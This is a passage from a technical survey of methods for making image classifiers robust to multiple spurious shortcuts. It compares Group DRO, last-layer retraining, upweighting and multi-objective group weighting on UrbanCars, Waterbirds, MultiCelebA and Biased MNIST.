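The simulations used data that obey the model's assumptions. Deep networks are a harder test of the rule's predictions because they learn their own features and are not linear. Alavi added four artificial shortcuts to small photographs of cats and dogs: a white or black patch in one corner, a red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and faint horizontal or vertical stripes. Each agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. A program draws these cues, so it can randomize any of them without altering the animal. For each of the 16 possible coverage sets, Alavi trained an 18-layer network from scratch five times and tested it on all 16 combinations of aligned and conflicting shortcuts.

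With no shortcuts covered, the networks correctly classified 99.2% of images drawn from the training mix and 0.0% of the worst group. Worst-group accuracy averaged 0.1% with one shortcut covered, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. The best partial set, which left only the tint uncovered, reached 22.1%. The rule explains why accuracy stayed low until all four were covered. The animal alone supports about 73% accuracy, which corresponds to a salience of roughly 1.0, while each shortcut has a salience of 2.94. Even one uncovered shortcut should therefore influence the prediction more than the animal does.

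The experiment allows 512 comparisons of one group's accuracy before and after one more shortcut is covered. They fall into three types.

| Newly covered shortcut in this group | Uncovered conflicting shortcuts that remain | Cases | Predicted accuracy | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conflicts | any number | 256 | rises | +28.1 points |
| aligned | at least one | 148 | falls | −32.7 points |
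| aligned | none | 108 | stays the same | −8.5 points |

Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of the cases, and 97.6% of those changes went in the predicted direction. The 97.6% includes drops in accuracy in the last type, which count as correct predictions because covering an aligned shortcut lowers the margin there. Without those drops, the share is still about 97%.

However, the prediction for the last type failed. With no conflicting shortcut left, the core feature should have been enough to keep accuracy unchanged. Instead, accuracy fell, and most of the loss came from covering the last remaining shortcut, which lowered accuracy in these groups by 24.5 points on average. The rule applies to images whose core feature indicates the correct class, but the network mistakes some dogs for cats when it relies on that feature alone. Aligned shortcuts had been correcting those mistakes until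 every shortcut was covered.

An additive model predicted the combined effect of shortcuts very well. For each test image, Alavi measured how much the network's score changed when one shortcut went from aligned to conflicting, then added up these single effects to predict the accuracy of groups with two or more conflicting shortcuts. The predictions accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy between groups and models. Additive scores are compatible with the large joint gap on UrbanCars, because an image's classification changes only when its total score crosses zero.

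### Coverage does not carry over to other shortcuts

Training a network to ignore four shortcuts might also make it rely less on others, because the training pushes it to use the animal instead. Alavi tested this by adding four more cues to the same photographs (a second corner patch, a central dot, a coloured stripe and a small checkerboard) and covering only the original four.

Accuracy on images in which only the new, uncovered shortcuts conflicted fell from an average of 89.7% to 47.3% across 15 groups. Eleven of the groups got significantly worse and none improved. Accuracy on the images the repair was meant to help, in which only the original shortcuts conflicted, rose from 98.0% to 100.0%. Eight redundant cues had protected the network against a few misleading ones, because when three conflicted, five still indicated the correct class. With four of those five gone, the three conflicting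 cues outweigh the one that remains.

Worst-group accuracy was 0.0% before and after, so it again did not reflect this damage. Covering all eight shortcuts raised it to 68.6%. A repair that covers less than the sufficient set can therefore make a classifier less accurate on most of the groups that matter, even though the theory guarantees that worst-group accuracy does not fall.

### Real photographs with a watermark

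Partial coverage looked nearly useless on the cat and dog data because the core feature was weak. Alavi's other main test has a strong core feature. It rebuilds Waterbirds with two shortcuts, a background that agrees with the bird type in 95% of training images and a semi-transparent watermark that agrees with it in 90%. The network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Covered | Both aligned | Only background conflicts | Only watermark conflicts | Both conflict |
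|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 99.6 | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| background | 99.3 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| watermark | 99.2 | 86.2 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| both | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 |

(Accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. The lowest group within each run averaged 98.2% with both shortcuts covered.)

Covering the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on images where only the watermark misleads, and covering the watermark lowered it by 5.7 points on images where only the background does. Worst-group accuracy still rose at every step. As the theory recommends, it was better to cover the more salient shortcut first. Covering only the background raised worst-group accuracy to about 93%, compared with about 86% for covering only the watermark. In a CLIP image network, covering the background likewise lowered accuracy on watermark-conflicting images from 98.4% to 94.8%, and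 covering the watermark lowered accuracy on background-conflicting images from 96.2% to 90.1%.

The rule is much less useful for predicting the size of these changes. In the original network, the bird contributed about 4.7 to the score on average, and the two shortcuts together contributed about 3.5. These averages satisfy the condition for sufficient coverage even with neither shortcut covered, yet the network misclassified a third of the fully conflicting images. The errors occur on images where the bird is harder than average to recognize and contributes far less than 4.7. Anyone who applies the condition to a trained network should therefore look at the distribution of margins across images rather than compare average saliences.

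### Correlated shortcuts

The Whac-a-Mole effect in Alavi's logistic model comes entirely from lost support, because covering one shortcut leaves the weights on the others unchanged. In an earlier theory, the classifier instead comes to rely more on the features that remain. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, study linear regression with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and the model uses the *minimum-norm* solution, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

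In one example with a single training point, a core feature and two shortcuts all equal 1 and the target is 2, so the three weights must add up to 2. Minimizing the sum of their squares makes each weight 2/3. If an engineer removes one shortcut, the two remaining weights must still add up to 2, so each grows by half, to 1, including the weight on the other shortcut.

For two shortcuts, the general formula for the weight on the first is

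$$w_1 = \frac{t_1 - r\,w_2}{1 + q_1}.$$

Here $t_1$ measures the first shortcut's overlap with the target in the training data, $r$ its overlap with the second shortcut, and $q_1$ its overlap with itself. In the example, $t_1 = 2$ and $r = q_1 = 1$. Removing the second shortcut sets $w_2$ to zero, which raises $w_1$ if $r$ and $w_2$ were both positive. This happens because both shortcuts had helped fit the same data, and the first now fits part of what the second did.

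Under the same theory, removing a shortcut can cause harm that the additive rule does not account for. The example has two more core features that do not vary in the training data, so the model cannot learn their weights directly. The shortcuts depend on these features, so any weight on a shortcut implies weights on them. The correct weight on one of these features is 2, but the implied weight is −2 with both shortcuts present and −3 after the removal. The removal therefore increases errors on any group in which that feature varies a lot.

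Khani and Liang found a small effect of this kind in photographs. They trained a network on 1,000 celebrity portraits to detect lipstick, with hair colour and earrings as additional inputs. When they dropped the hair-colour input, accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.3% on people who wore earrings but no lipstick. The photographs still showed the hair, so the experiment removed the recorded attribute but not the visual cue.

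The additive rule can also be wrong about how much coverage is necessary when shortcuts are correlated. Suppose the background and the object are each right 95% of the time but always agree. Together they provide only as much evidence as one cue, 2.94 points. With a 90% core, the margin when both mislead is −0.75 instead of the −3.69 that the additive rule gives. Randomizing the object alone does not help with these images, because the background still supplies all 2.94 points. If the classifier relied on both equally before, its weight on the background doubles. Strongly correlated shortcuts therefore need to be covered together, and adding their separate log-odds overstates how badly the classifier will do.

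### Choosing among many recorded attributes

Sometimes a dataset records dozens of attributes and it is unclear which are shortcuts. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, consider a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The records might include the type of camera and the patient's sex, sugar intake and other illnesses. All of these may be correlated with the disease, but only some, such as the type of camera, directly change how the photograph looks. Sugar intake probably affects the retina only through the disease, so the network cannot use it as a separate visual cue.

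Zheng and Makar prove that it is enough to make the label independent of the attributes that directly affect the image, for example by reweighting the training data. With unlimited data, the best classifier then has the same average loss however the correlation between those attributes and the label changes. Their procedure for finding the attributes has two steps:

1. Discard any attribute that is independent of the label once all the other attributes are known.
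2. Keep an attribute from the rest only if the image still carries information about it once the label and all the other attributes are known.

Statistical tests of independence work poorly on whole images, so the procedure first trains a network to predict the attributes from the image and then applies the second test to the network's predictions on separate data.

This approach permits correlated shortcuts, which the additive rule does not, but it needs attribute labels for training and cannot find unrecorded shortcuts. The training data must also include every combination of class and relevant attribute values that could occur if the two were independent. Dropping irrelevant attributes makes this requirement easier to meet because it leaves fewer combinations to cover.

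The two theories use different standards for a sufficient set. Zheng and Makar require the classifier's average loss to stay constant, so even a weak shortcut belongs in the set if it affects the image and is correlated with the label. Alavi requires only that the classifier still give the right answer when the core feature is intact, so weak shortcuts can remain. An engineer with many attribute labels could use the causal tests to shorten the list, then prioritize what is left by salience.

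### Features the network has not learned, and cues worth keeping

Unlike the linear model, which has fixed features, a network learns its features, and what it learns depends on which shortcuts are available. In one of Alavi's cat and dog runs, randomizing the stripes moved the ordinary network's score by only 0.08 on average. After training that covered the other three shortcuts, the same change moved the score by 2.97. Ranking the shortcuts before that training would have put the stripes last, and they might not have been covered at all. Salience therefore needs to be measured again after each round of training.

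Removing shortcuts from the training signal helps only if the network has learned, or can learn, the core feature. On cats and dogs, retraining only the last layer with all four shortcuts covered gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network, because the original backbone had learned almost nothing about the animals. On the watermarked Waterbirds images, where pretraining had already supplied bird features, the same shortcut-free training of the last layer reached 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network.

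Covering a shortcut also discards useful evidence when the core feature is unreliable. Removing all four shortcuts from the cat and dog networks lowered accuracy on the training mix from 99.2% to 73.0%. In the Waterbirds experiment, where the birds are easy to recognize, accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 98.5%. The large loss is worth accepting if the patch, tint, border and stripes will stop matching the label after deployment. If one of them were certain to stay reliable, covering it would give up useful information without improving robustness. The rule gives the consequences of covering a cue, but someone who knows where the classifier will be used has to judge whether the cue can be trusted there. Each added edit also risks damaging the object, which would weaken the core feature that the calculation depends on.

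## Training on labelled combinations of attributes

When annotators have recorded every shortcut in every training image, an engineer can address them all at once by changing how much each intersection group counts in training. The model must then learn a reliable rule from very few conflicting images without memorizing them, which is difficult. In UrbanCars, the two groups where both shortcuts conflict with the class label have only 10 training images each.

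### Equal weight for every group

*Upweighting* multiplies each image's loss by $N/n_g$, where $N$ is the number of training images and $n_g$ is the size of the image's group. Training then minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{N}{n_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) = \sum_{g} L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, so every group contributes equally. On UrbanCars, a fully aligned image gets a weight of about 2.2, an image with one misleading cue 42, and a fully conflicting image 800. In the reweighted data, the background and the object each match the car half the time, so neither predicts the class. *Upsampling* has the same aim, but draws images from rare groups more often instead of multiplying their loss.

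*Subsampling*, which shrinks every group to the size of the smallest, left about 800 images when only one UrbanCars shortcut was labelled. With both labelled, it leaves 80 images (8 groups of 10), or 1% of the training set.

Loss weights matter less once a network fits all its training images. If it has memorized the ten images of trucks in an alley next to a hydrant, their loss is close to zero, and multiplying it by 800 changes little.

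### Group DRO: minimizing the worst group's loss

Group DRO minimizes the largest group loss instead of the sum. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, give the objective in two equivalent forms:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q}\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

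They are equal because a weighted average of the group losses is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. The second form is easier to optimize because the weights can change gradually. Training repeats three steps:

1. Compute each group's average loss on the current batch of images.
2. Multiply each weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

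If the step size $\eta$ is 0.01 and one group's loss stays one unit above another's, the first group's weight relative to the second grows by about 1% per step and by a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps.

Group DRO also stops working when the network memorizes the training set. On the CelebA hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% after full training. Both fitted practically every training image, so no group had a high training loss for Group DRO to reduce. Making the penalty on large weights 1,000 times stronger than usual prevented this. It raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, while ERM with the same penalty reached only 37.8%. Stopping training early also worked, with 88.3% for Group DRO and 25.0% for ERM.

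Even with a strong penalty, the model generalizes worse on small groups. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a tunable constant. On UrbanCars, the added term would be 19 times as large for a fully conflicting group as for a fully aligned one.

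Ten photographs may be a poor sample of all the trucks that appear in alleys next to hydrants. Jo and colleagues' version of Group DRO therefore also guards against shifts within each group, by letting the images' features move a limited distance in the direction that most increases the loss. This distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$, so smaller groups get more protection. They found that existing methods could fail badly when the minority images in the test set differed from those in training, even if the only change was how the data had been split.

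### One output layer for each combination

When both shortcuts in UrbanCars are labelled, domain-independent training gives a shared backbone four output layers, one for each combination of background and co-occurring object. During training, each image's loss uses only the layer for that image's combination. Both cues are constant within a combination, so they cannot help that layer distinguish the classes.

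Each layer can still learn how common the classes are. The layer for urban backgrounds with urban objects sees 3,610 urban cars and 10 country cars, which favours "urban" by log-odds of 5.89. The layer for country backgrounds with country objects has the opposite preference, and the two mixed layers see equal numbers of each class. At test time the classifier adds up the scores from all four layers:

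$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \sum_{d=1}^{4} s_{d,y}(x),$$

where $s_{d,y}$ is layer $d$'s score for class $y$. In the ideal case the opposite preferences cancel. The classifier needs no attribute labels for new images, because it always uses every layer.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is the repair that Kirichenko and colleagues built on their finding that a biased network's backbone often contains the right features. It has two stages. First, ERM trains the whole network on the ordinary training set. Then the engineer freezes the backbone $\phi$ and fits a new last layer $W$ on a smaller, group-balanced set $B$:

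$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B} \ell\big(W\phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_1.$$

The second term discourages large weights and sets many weights to zero. This stage is ordinary logistic regression, so it takes minutes. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that it requires a small dataset in which the shortcuts do not predict the class. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using images that the backbone was not trained on, and found that reusing training images gave significantly worse results.

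DFR cannot recover information that is missing from the final features. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to features selected from all layers instead, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

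### UrbanCars with both shortcuts labelled

Li and colleagues tested four of these methods with labels for both shortcuts and used the same labels to decide when to stop training. The last column adds the joint gap to the training-mix accuracy.

| Method | Training mix | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Accuracy when both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 | 28.4 |
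| Group DRO | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 | 75.2 |
| Domain-independent | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 | 89.4 |
| Subsampling | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 | 64.8 |
| DFR | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 | 44.5 |

Every method narrowed all three gaps, unlike in the experiments with labels for one shortcut. But training-mix accuracy also fell, which accounts for some of the apparent improvement. When only the background conflicts, ERM's accuracy is 82.3%. Group DRO (80.7%), DFR (79.0%) and subsampling (66.4%) do worse on these images despite their smaller gaps, and only domain-independent training (86.8%) does better.

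Domain-independent training came closest to ignoring both cues, with accuracy between about 87% and 89% on all four alignment patterns, but it lowered training-mix accuracy by 8.6 points. Group DRO lowered it by 6.0 points and remained much weaker on fully conflicting images. Subsampling lowered it by 26.5 points, presumably because 80 images are too few to learn to recognize cars well. Its gaps were small mostly because its accuracy was mediocre on all four patterns.

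*Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) added simpler baselines to this comparison. Upweighting reached 93.4% on the training mix and 80.0% on fully conflicting images, beating Group DRO on both. Upsampling reached 92.8% and 76.0%. With two labelled shortcuts, Group DRO's more elaborate way of choosing group weights gave no advantage over fixed weights.

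### Grouping images by alignment pattern

Kim and colleagues also proposed a method designed for several labelled shortcuts. It changes both the groups and the way training sets their weights.

For each class, the method finds the most common value of each attribute and treats images with that value as aligned on that attribute. Images with the same alignment pattern form one group, whatever their class. With $D$ shortcuts there are $2^D$ groups, however many classes there are. UrbanCars has four groups instead of eight. For a dataset of coloured handwritten digits with ten classes and two shortcuts, Kim and colleagues also use four groups, where Group DRO needs 40.

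Each of these groups contains every class, so each poses the full classification task. A network can reduce its loss on a single-class group just by predicting that class more often, but it cannot do so on the fully conflicting group, which contains both trucks in town and sedans in the country. If the network relies more on the background, it improves on the two groups whose backgrounds are aligned and gets worse on the other two. Kim and colleagues treat such a conflict between groups as a sign that the network is using a shortcut, since recognizing the car itself improves performance on all four groups.

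The method therefore treats the group losses as separate objectives. A network is *Pareto-optimal* if no other setting of its parameters does at least as well on every group and better on at least one. That is too hard to find for a deep network, so the method looks for a weaker property, *Pareto stationarity*. A network has this property if some set of non-negative weights $w_g$, adding up to 1, makes the groups' gradients cancel:

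$$\sum_g w_g \nabla_\theta L_g(\theta) = 0.$$

A loss rises fastest in the direction of its gradient, so training steps go the opposite way. At a point where the groups' weighted gradients sum to zero, no small step can lower every group's loss in proportion to the step's size. An earlier algorithm, MGDA, searches for such a point by choosing the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible.

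A small example shows why this can discourage shortcuts. Suppose a classifier has two adjustable weights, one on the background and one on the car's shape. Images with an aligned background give the step (+3, +1), and images with a conflicting background give (−1, +1). Averaging the two steps equally gives (+1, +1), which still increases reliance on the background. If the first step instead counts for 1/4 of the average and the second for 3/4, the background parts cancel and the result is (0, +1). This is also the shortest step that any weighted average of the two can produce.

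### How the group weights change

To keep the weights positive and their sum equal to 1, Kim and colleagues compute them from unrestricted numbers $a_g$ with a softmax, $w_g = e^{a_g}/\sum_h e^{a_h}$. The loss for choosing the weights is

$$J(a,\lambda) = \sum_g w_g L_g(\theta) \;+\; \lambda \Big\lVert \sum_g w_g \nabla_\theta L_g(\theta) \Big\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the weighted training loss, and the second is the squared length of the combined gradient. Training starts with equal weights and $\lambda = 0$, then alternates between two kinds of update:

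1. For $U$ steps (10 on UrbanCars), hold the group weights fixed and adjust the network to reduce $\sum_g w_g L_g$.
2. Take one step that changes $a$ to reduce $J$, and one that changes $\lambda$ to increase it.

The derivative of $J$ with respect to $\lambda$ is the squared length of the combined gradient, which is never negative. So $\lambda$ can only grow, which gives the second term more weight until the gradients nearly cancel.

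The first term changes the weights in the opposite direction from Group DRO. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_g}\sum_h w_h L_h = w_g\,(L_g - \bar L), \qquad \bar L = \sum_h w_h L_h.$$

Reducing $J$ therefore raises the weight of any group whose loss is below the weighted average $\bar L$. Group DRO instead raises the weight of groups with high loss, which seems more sensible because the network does badly on those groups.

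But both methods use only the training loss. Under ERM, the fully conflicting group has high training and test losses, which fits the assumption behind Group DRO. Kim and colleagues found that when all groups are weighted equally, the network soon memorizes this tiny group. Its training loss then falls to the lowest of the four, even though its test loss remains the highest. Group DRO then reduces the group's weight just when the network has stopped learning anything general from it. In their measurements, the weights of both fully conflicting groups fell under Group DRO, while the weight of the single fully conflicting group rose under the new method.

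The gradient term has the same effect, because the shortest combination usually gives more weight to groups with small gradients. In the example above, the conflicting group's step has length 1.4 and the aligned group's has length 3.2, and the conflicting group gets three quarters of the weight. A memorized group also has small gradients, so it usually gets more weight too.

Kim and colleagues argue that this leads to a solution that minimizes the largest group loss. Their argument is empirical and doesn't guarantee that result. It assumes that low training loss is a sign of memorization, but a group can also have a low loss because the network has properly learned it. If the fully conflicting group were too large to memorize easily, the first term would reduce its weight while the network still performed poorly on it.

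### MultiCelebA with two shortcuts

Kim and colleagues built MultiCelebA to test these methods on real photographs. The task is to decide whether a face in CelebA has high cheekbones, with gender and age as shortcuts. They chose these attributes after training a network on images in which gender and age always matched the cheekbone label. The network learned both more readily than cheekbones.

The photographs are real, but the researchers made the shortcuts artificially strong by removing images until gender and age each aligned with the cheekbone label in 95.3% of the training set. As a result, most people with high cheekbones are young women, and most people without them are older men. Only 150 of the 66,952 training images conflict with both shortcuts: 110 of older men with high cheekbones and 40 of young women without them.

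All the methods below except ERM use labels for both shortcuts. LISA trains on blends of two images that have either the same class and different attributes, or the same attributes and different classes.

| Method | Training mix | Both aligned | Only age conflicts | Only gender conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0 | 98.2 | 89.2 | 58.2 | 19.0 |
| Upsampling | 82.6 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 76.7 | 75.6 |
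| Upweighting | 83.4 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| Group DRO | 83.5 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 74.6 |
| Subsampling | 80.3 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| LISA | 84.5 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 77.6 |
| DFR, refitted on training images | 85.5 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 46.7 | 28.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | 84.3 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |

Kim and colleagues' method had the highest accuracy on fully conflicting images, 8.0 points above Group DRO and 3.9 above upweighting. The lead over upweighting is less certain, since upweighting's accuracy on this group had a standard deviation of 3.6 points over three runs. Subsampling did much better here than on UrbanCars, perhaps because the smallest group has 40 images instead of 10, which leaves 320 for training.

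Every method lowers accuracy on the training mix by at least 11.5 points. Cheekbones seem to be a weak core feature, so a classifier that stops using gender and age has little else to rely on. No method that came close to treating the four patterns equally exceeded 85% accuracy.

Removing parts of the method shows which of them matter. The average in the next table is over the four alignment patterns.

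| How training sets the group weights | Both conflict | Average |
|---|---|---|
| fixed and equal | 78.4 | 79.2 |
| loss term only | 78.0 | 77.3 |
| gradient term only (MGDA) | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| both terms | 82.6 | 82.9 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the gradient term. On its own, the loss term does slightly worse than equal weights, and adding it to the gradient term gains only 0.6 points on average. The loss term may make training more stable, since adding it reduced the standard deviation on fully conflicting images from 3.2 points to 1.0, but three runs are too few to be sure.

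The grouping matters as much as the weighting. When Kim and colleagues applied their weight updates to the usual intersection groups, average accuracy fell from 82.9% to 79.2%, the same as with fixed weights. The new grouping does not help other methods much. It left Group DRO's average almost unchanged (78.8% against 78.4%) and lowered its accuracy on fully conflicting images from 74.6% to 71.8%. Subsampling's accuracy on those images fell from 78.0% to 67.0%. One likely reason is that balancing only the alignment patterns leaves the classes unequal, with about 440 images of high cheekbones and 160 of low ones.

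The interval $U$ between weight updates had almost no effect on average accuracy, but it shifted accuracy between groups. Increasing $U$ from 1 to 30 raised accuracy on fully conflicting images from 80.8% to 85.0% and lowered it on fully aligned images from 84.2% to 79.3%. An engineer who tunes $U$ only for the worst group will therefore lose accuracy on common images.

On UrbanCars, the method reached 91.8% accuracy on the training mix and 87.6% on fully conflicting images. Kim and colleagues describe this as clearly better than other methods that use shortcut labels, but they did not compare it with domain-independent training. In Li and colleagues' experiment, domain-independent training did better on fully conflicting images (89.4%) but worse on the training mix (89.0%), so the choice between the two depends on how much accuracy on the training mix matters. On the coloured-digit dataset,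 the new method also trailed Group DRO on fully conflicting images, with 48.1% against 52.3%.

### Why last-layer retraining failed, then worked

DFR was among the weakest methods in both comparisons above. But when Alavi reran several methods on a rebuilt copy of UrbanCars in November 2026, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy of those trained with group labels. It reached 86.9%, compared with 80.5% for Group DRO and 20.0% for ERM. The next table gives accuracy over both fully conflicting groups together, so that the results can be compared directly with the 2023 experiment.

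| Method | 2023: training mix | 2023: both conflict | 2026: training mix | 2026: both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | 28.4 | 98.5 | 37.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 | 75.2 | 95.0 | 84.3 |
| DFR | 89.7 | 44.5 | 94.2 | 90.6 |

The most important difference is the data used to refit the last layer. Li and colleagues drew the balanced set from the training images, which gave them 10 images per group, or 80 in total. Kim and colleagues also used only training images, because the share of minority images affects the results and they wanted every method to have the same data. Alavi used the validation set, which has 125 images per group, none of which the backbone had trained on. Alavi also averaged the last layer over 20 balanced subsets.

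The small number of images only partly explains DFR's low accuracy. Subsampling trains on a balanced set of the same size, yet it reached 64.8% on fully conflicting UrbanCars images, compared with 44.5% for DFR. On MultiCelebA, subsampling reached 78.0% and DFR 28.5%. Unlike subsampling, DFR starts from a backbone that has already trained on these images. If the backbone has memorized them, its features may separate the classes without relying on the car's shape. Training a new last layer on the same images would then do little to reduce the use of shortcuts. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' warning against reusing training images.

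Kim and colleagues offered a different explanation, that ERM does not learn good enough features when there are several shortcuts. Alavi's results count against this on UrbanCars, where DFR succeeded with a frozen ERM backbone. Alavi also retrained the last layer on training images with randomly swapped backgrounds and objects and reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, so the frozen features clearly contained enough information about the car. On MultiCelebA, however, Kim and colleagues did not try refitting the last layer on held-out images, so the backbone's features could still be the problem there.

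Alavi's rerun also used a different training schedule, so it does not isolate the effect of this one change. ERM and Group DRO each did about 9 points better on fully conflicting images than in 2023. But DFR gained 46 points, far more than a generally better training setup would explain. DFR also beat Group DRO, 89.6% to 85.6%, on Alavi's Waterbirds images with a background and a watermark shortcut.

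Group DRO may perform better than these figures suggest. Alavi did not tune the methods individually and used an ordinary weight penalty, although Sagawa and colleagues had found that much stronger ones helped. Kim and colleagues tried strong penalties but report that these did not work as intended when the fully conflicting group was extremely small. Alavi's comparison does not include the multi-objective method from Kim and colleagues, so it is unclear whether that method would beat DFR with held-out data.

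DFR's advantage depends on having a balanced held-out set. Its 1,000 UrbanCars validation images need 2,000 attribute labels, while Group DRO needs 16,000 more for the training set. But 250 of those validation images conflict with both shortcuts, compared with only 20 in the whole training set, or one in 400. Finding 250 such images in data with the training mix would require searching about 100,000 images.

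## What happens as the number of attributes grows

Suppose there are two classes and $k$ two-valued shortcuts, each of which agrees with the class in 95% of images, independently of the others. There are then $2^{k+1}$ intersection groups, and a fraction $0.05^k$ of the images conflict with every shortcut. Such images are rare with two shortcuts, and with four, a dataset of ordinary size will probably contain none.

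| Shortcuts | Groups | Fully conflicting share | Expected number in 8,000 images | Images needed to expect 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5% | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25% | 20 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.0125% | 1 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.000625% | 0.05 | 3.2 million |

Each added shortcut doubles the number of groups and makes the smallest ones 20 times smaller, while the other groups shrink too. With four shortcuts and 8,000 images, each class has on average 3,258 fully aligned images, 171 in each group with one conflicting shortcut, 9 in each group with two, and half an image in each group with three. About seven of the 32 groups would be empty.

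### What empty and tiny groups do to training and testing

Under upweighting, an image alone in its group would count as much as all 3,258 fully aligned images of its class combined, and the network can memorize that one image. An empty group gets no weight, which leaves the remaining data unbalanced. For example, if no group with three or four conflicts has any images, each class has 11 alignment patterns left: one without conflicts, four with one conflict and six with two. Even if all 11 count equally, each shortcut still agrees with the class 64% of the time.

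The shortcuts are even more useful in combination. A classifier could follow the majority of the four shortcuts and use the object only when they split two against two. If the object alone supports 73% accuracy, this rule would be right 100% of the time on five patterns and 73% of the time on the other six. Its average would be 85%, compared with 73% for a classifier that used only the object. Balanced training therefore favors the shortcut rule, even though the rule gets every image with three or four conflicts wrong.

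Group DRO has the same problem. An empty group has no loss to reduce, and the highest error rate among the non-empty groups is 27% under either rule, so Group DRO would do little to favor the classifier that uses only the object. The 8,000 images would probably include about four with three conflicts, but a network can memorize those as well.

Small test groups also make worst-group accuracy look lower than it is. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate in every group, and the test set has 1,000 images split equally among the groups. By chance alone, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 75% with 8 groups and about 65% with 32. Scores from benchmarks with different numbers of groups are therefore hard to compare unless the test groups are large.

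### Three, four and seven shortcuts in practice

The cat and dog photographs that Alavi used to study coverage match this example exactly, including the number of training images (8,000). A program draws the shortcuts, so all 2,000 test photographs can appear with every alignment pattern, which let Alavi avoid the measurement problem. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.4% and DFR 43.6%, both below the 50% that guessing would score. Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a second network with extra weight on the images the first one got wrong, reached 0.2%.

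Alavi attributes these failures to the nearly empty groups. The weak core feature also makes the task hard, but it can't be the whole explanation, because randomizing all four shortcuts in the same 8,000 photographs raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. Those edits could put any combination of shortcuts on any animal, including combinations missing from the original training set.

The evidence for three shortcuts is less direct. One version of MultiCelebA adds a slightly open mouth as a third shortcut, alongside gender and age. Kim and colleagues took networks trained with shortcut labels for only gender and age and tested them on groups that also distinguished open and closed mouths.

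| Method | Conflict with gender and age | Conflict with all three |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 19.0 | 11.1 |
| Group DRO | 74.6 | 61.4 |
| Upweighting | 78.7 | 63.4 |
| Subsampling | 78.0 | 65.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | 82.6 | 70.0 |

This experiment measures how well a method that corrects for two shortcuts holds up against a third, unlabelled one. Kim and colleagues cite it as evidence that their method scales beyond two shortcuts, but it can't show what happens when a method has to balance all 16 groups. When the mouth also conflicted, their method lost 12.6 points and Group DRO lost 13.2, so their method's lead stayed about the same. The third shortcut was fairly weak. Images that conflict with all three make up 0.07% of the training data, compared with 0.22% for gender and age, so the mouth shortcut fails in about a third of the images where the other two do. If it had been independent and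 as strong as gender or age, only 0.01% of the images would have conflicted with all three.

*An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduces a more severe test, Biased MNIST, which has seven shortcuts. Each image contains a handwritten digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. The shortcuts are the digit's colour and position, the background colour, the type and colour of a texture, and the shape and colour of distracting objects. Each has ten possible values, and in 70% of training images it takes the value associated with the digit. In the test set, none of them predicts the digit.

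Shrestha and colleagues first gave each method labels for one shortcut at a time and averaged the results. ERM, which needs no labels, classified 42.0% of test images correctly, compared with 30.1% for upweighting and 27.2% for Group DRO. They then added labels in order of how strongly the ERM network had relied on each cue, starting with the distractors' shape and then the texture, until all seven shortcuts had labels. All five label-based methods stayed less accurate than ERM throughout. Three of them, including Group DRO, got worse as labels were added, while upweighting and a method that trains the network to make the attributes hard to predict from its features did not.

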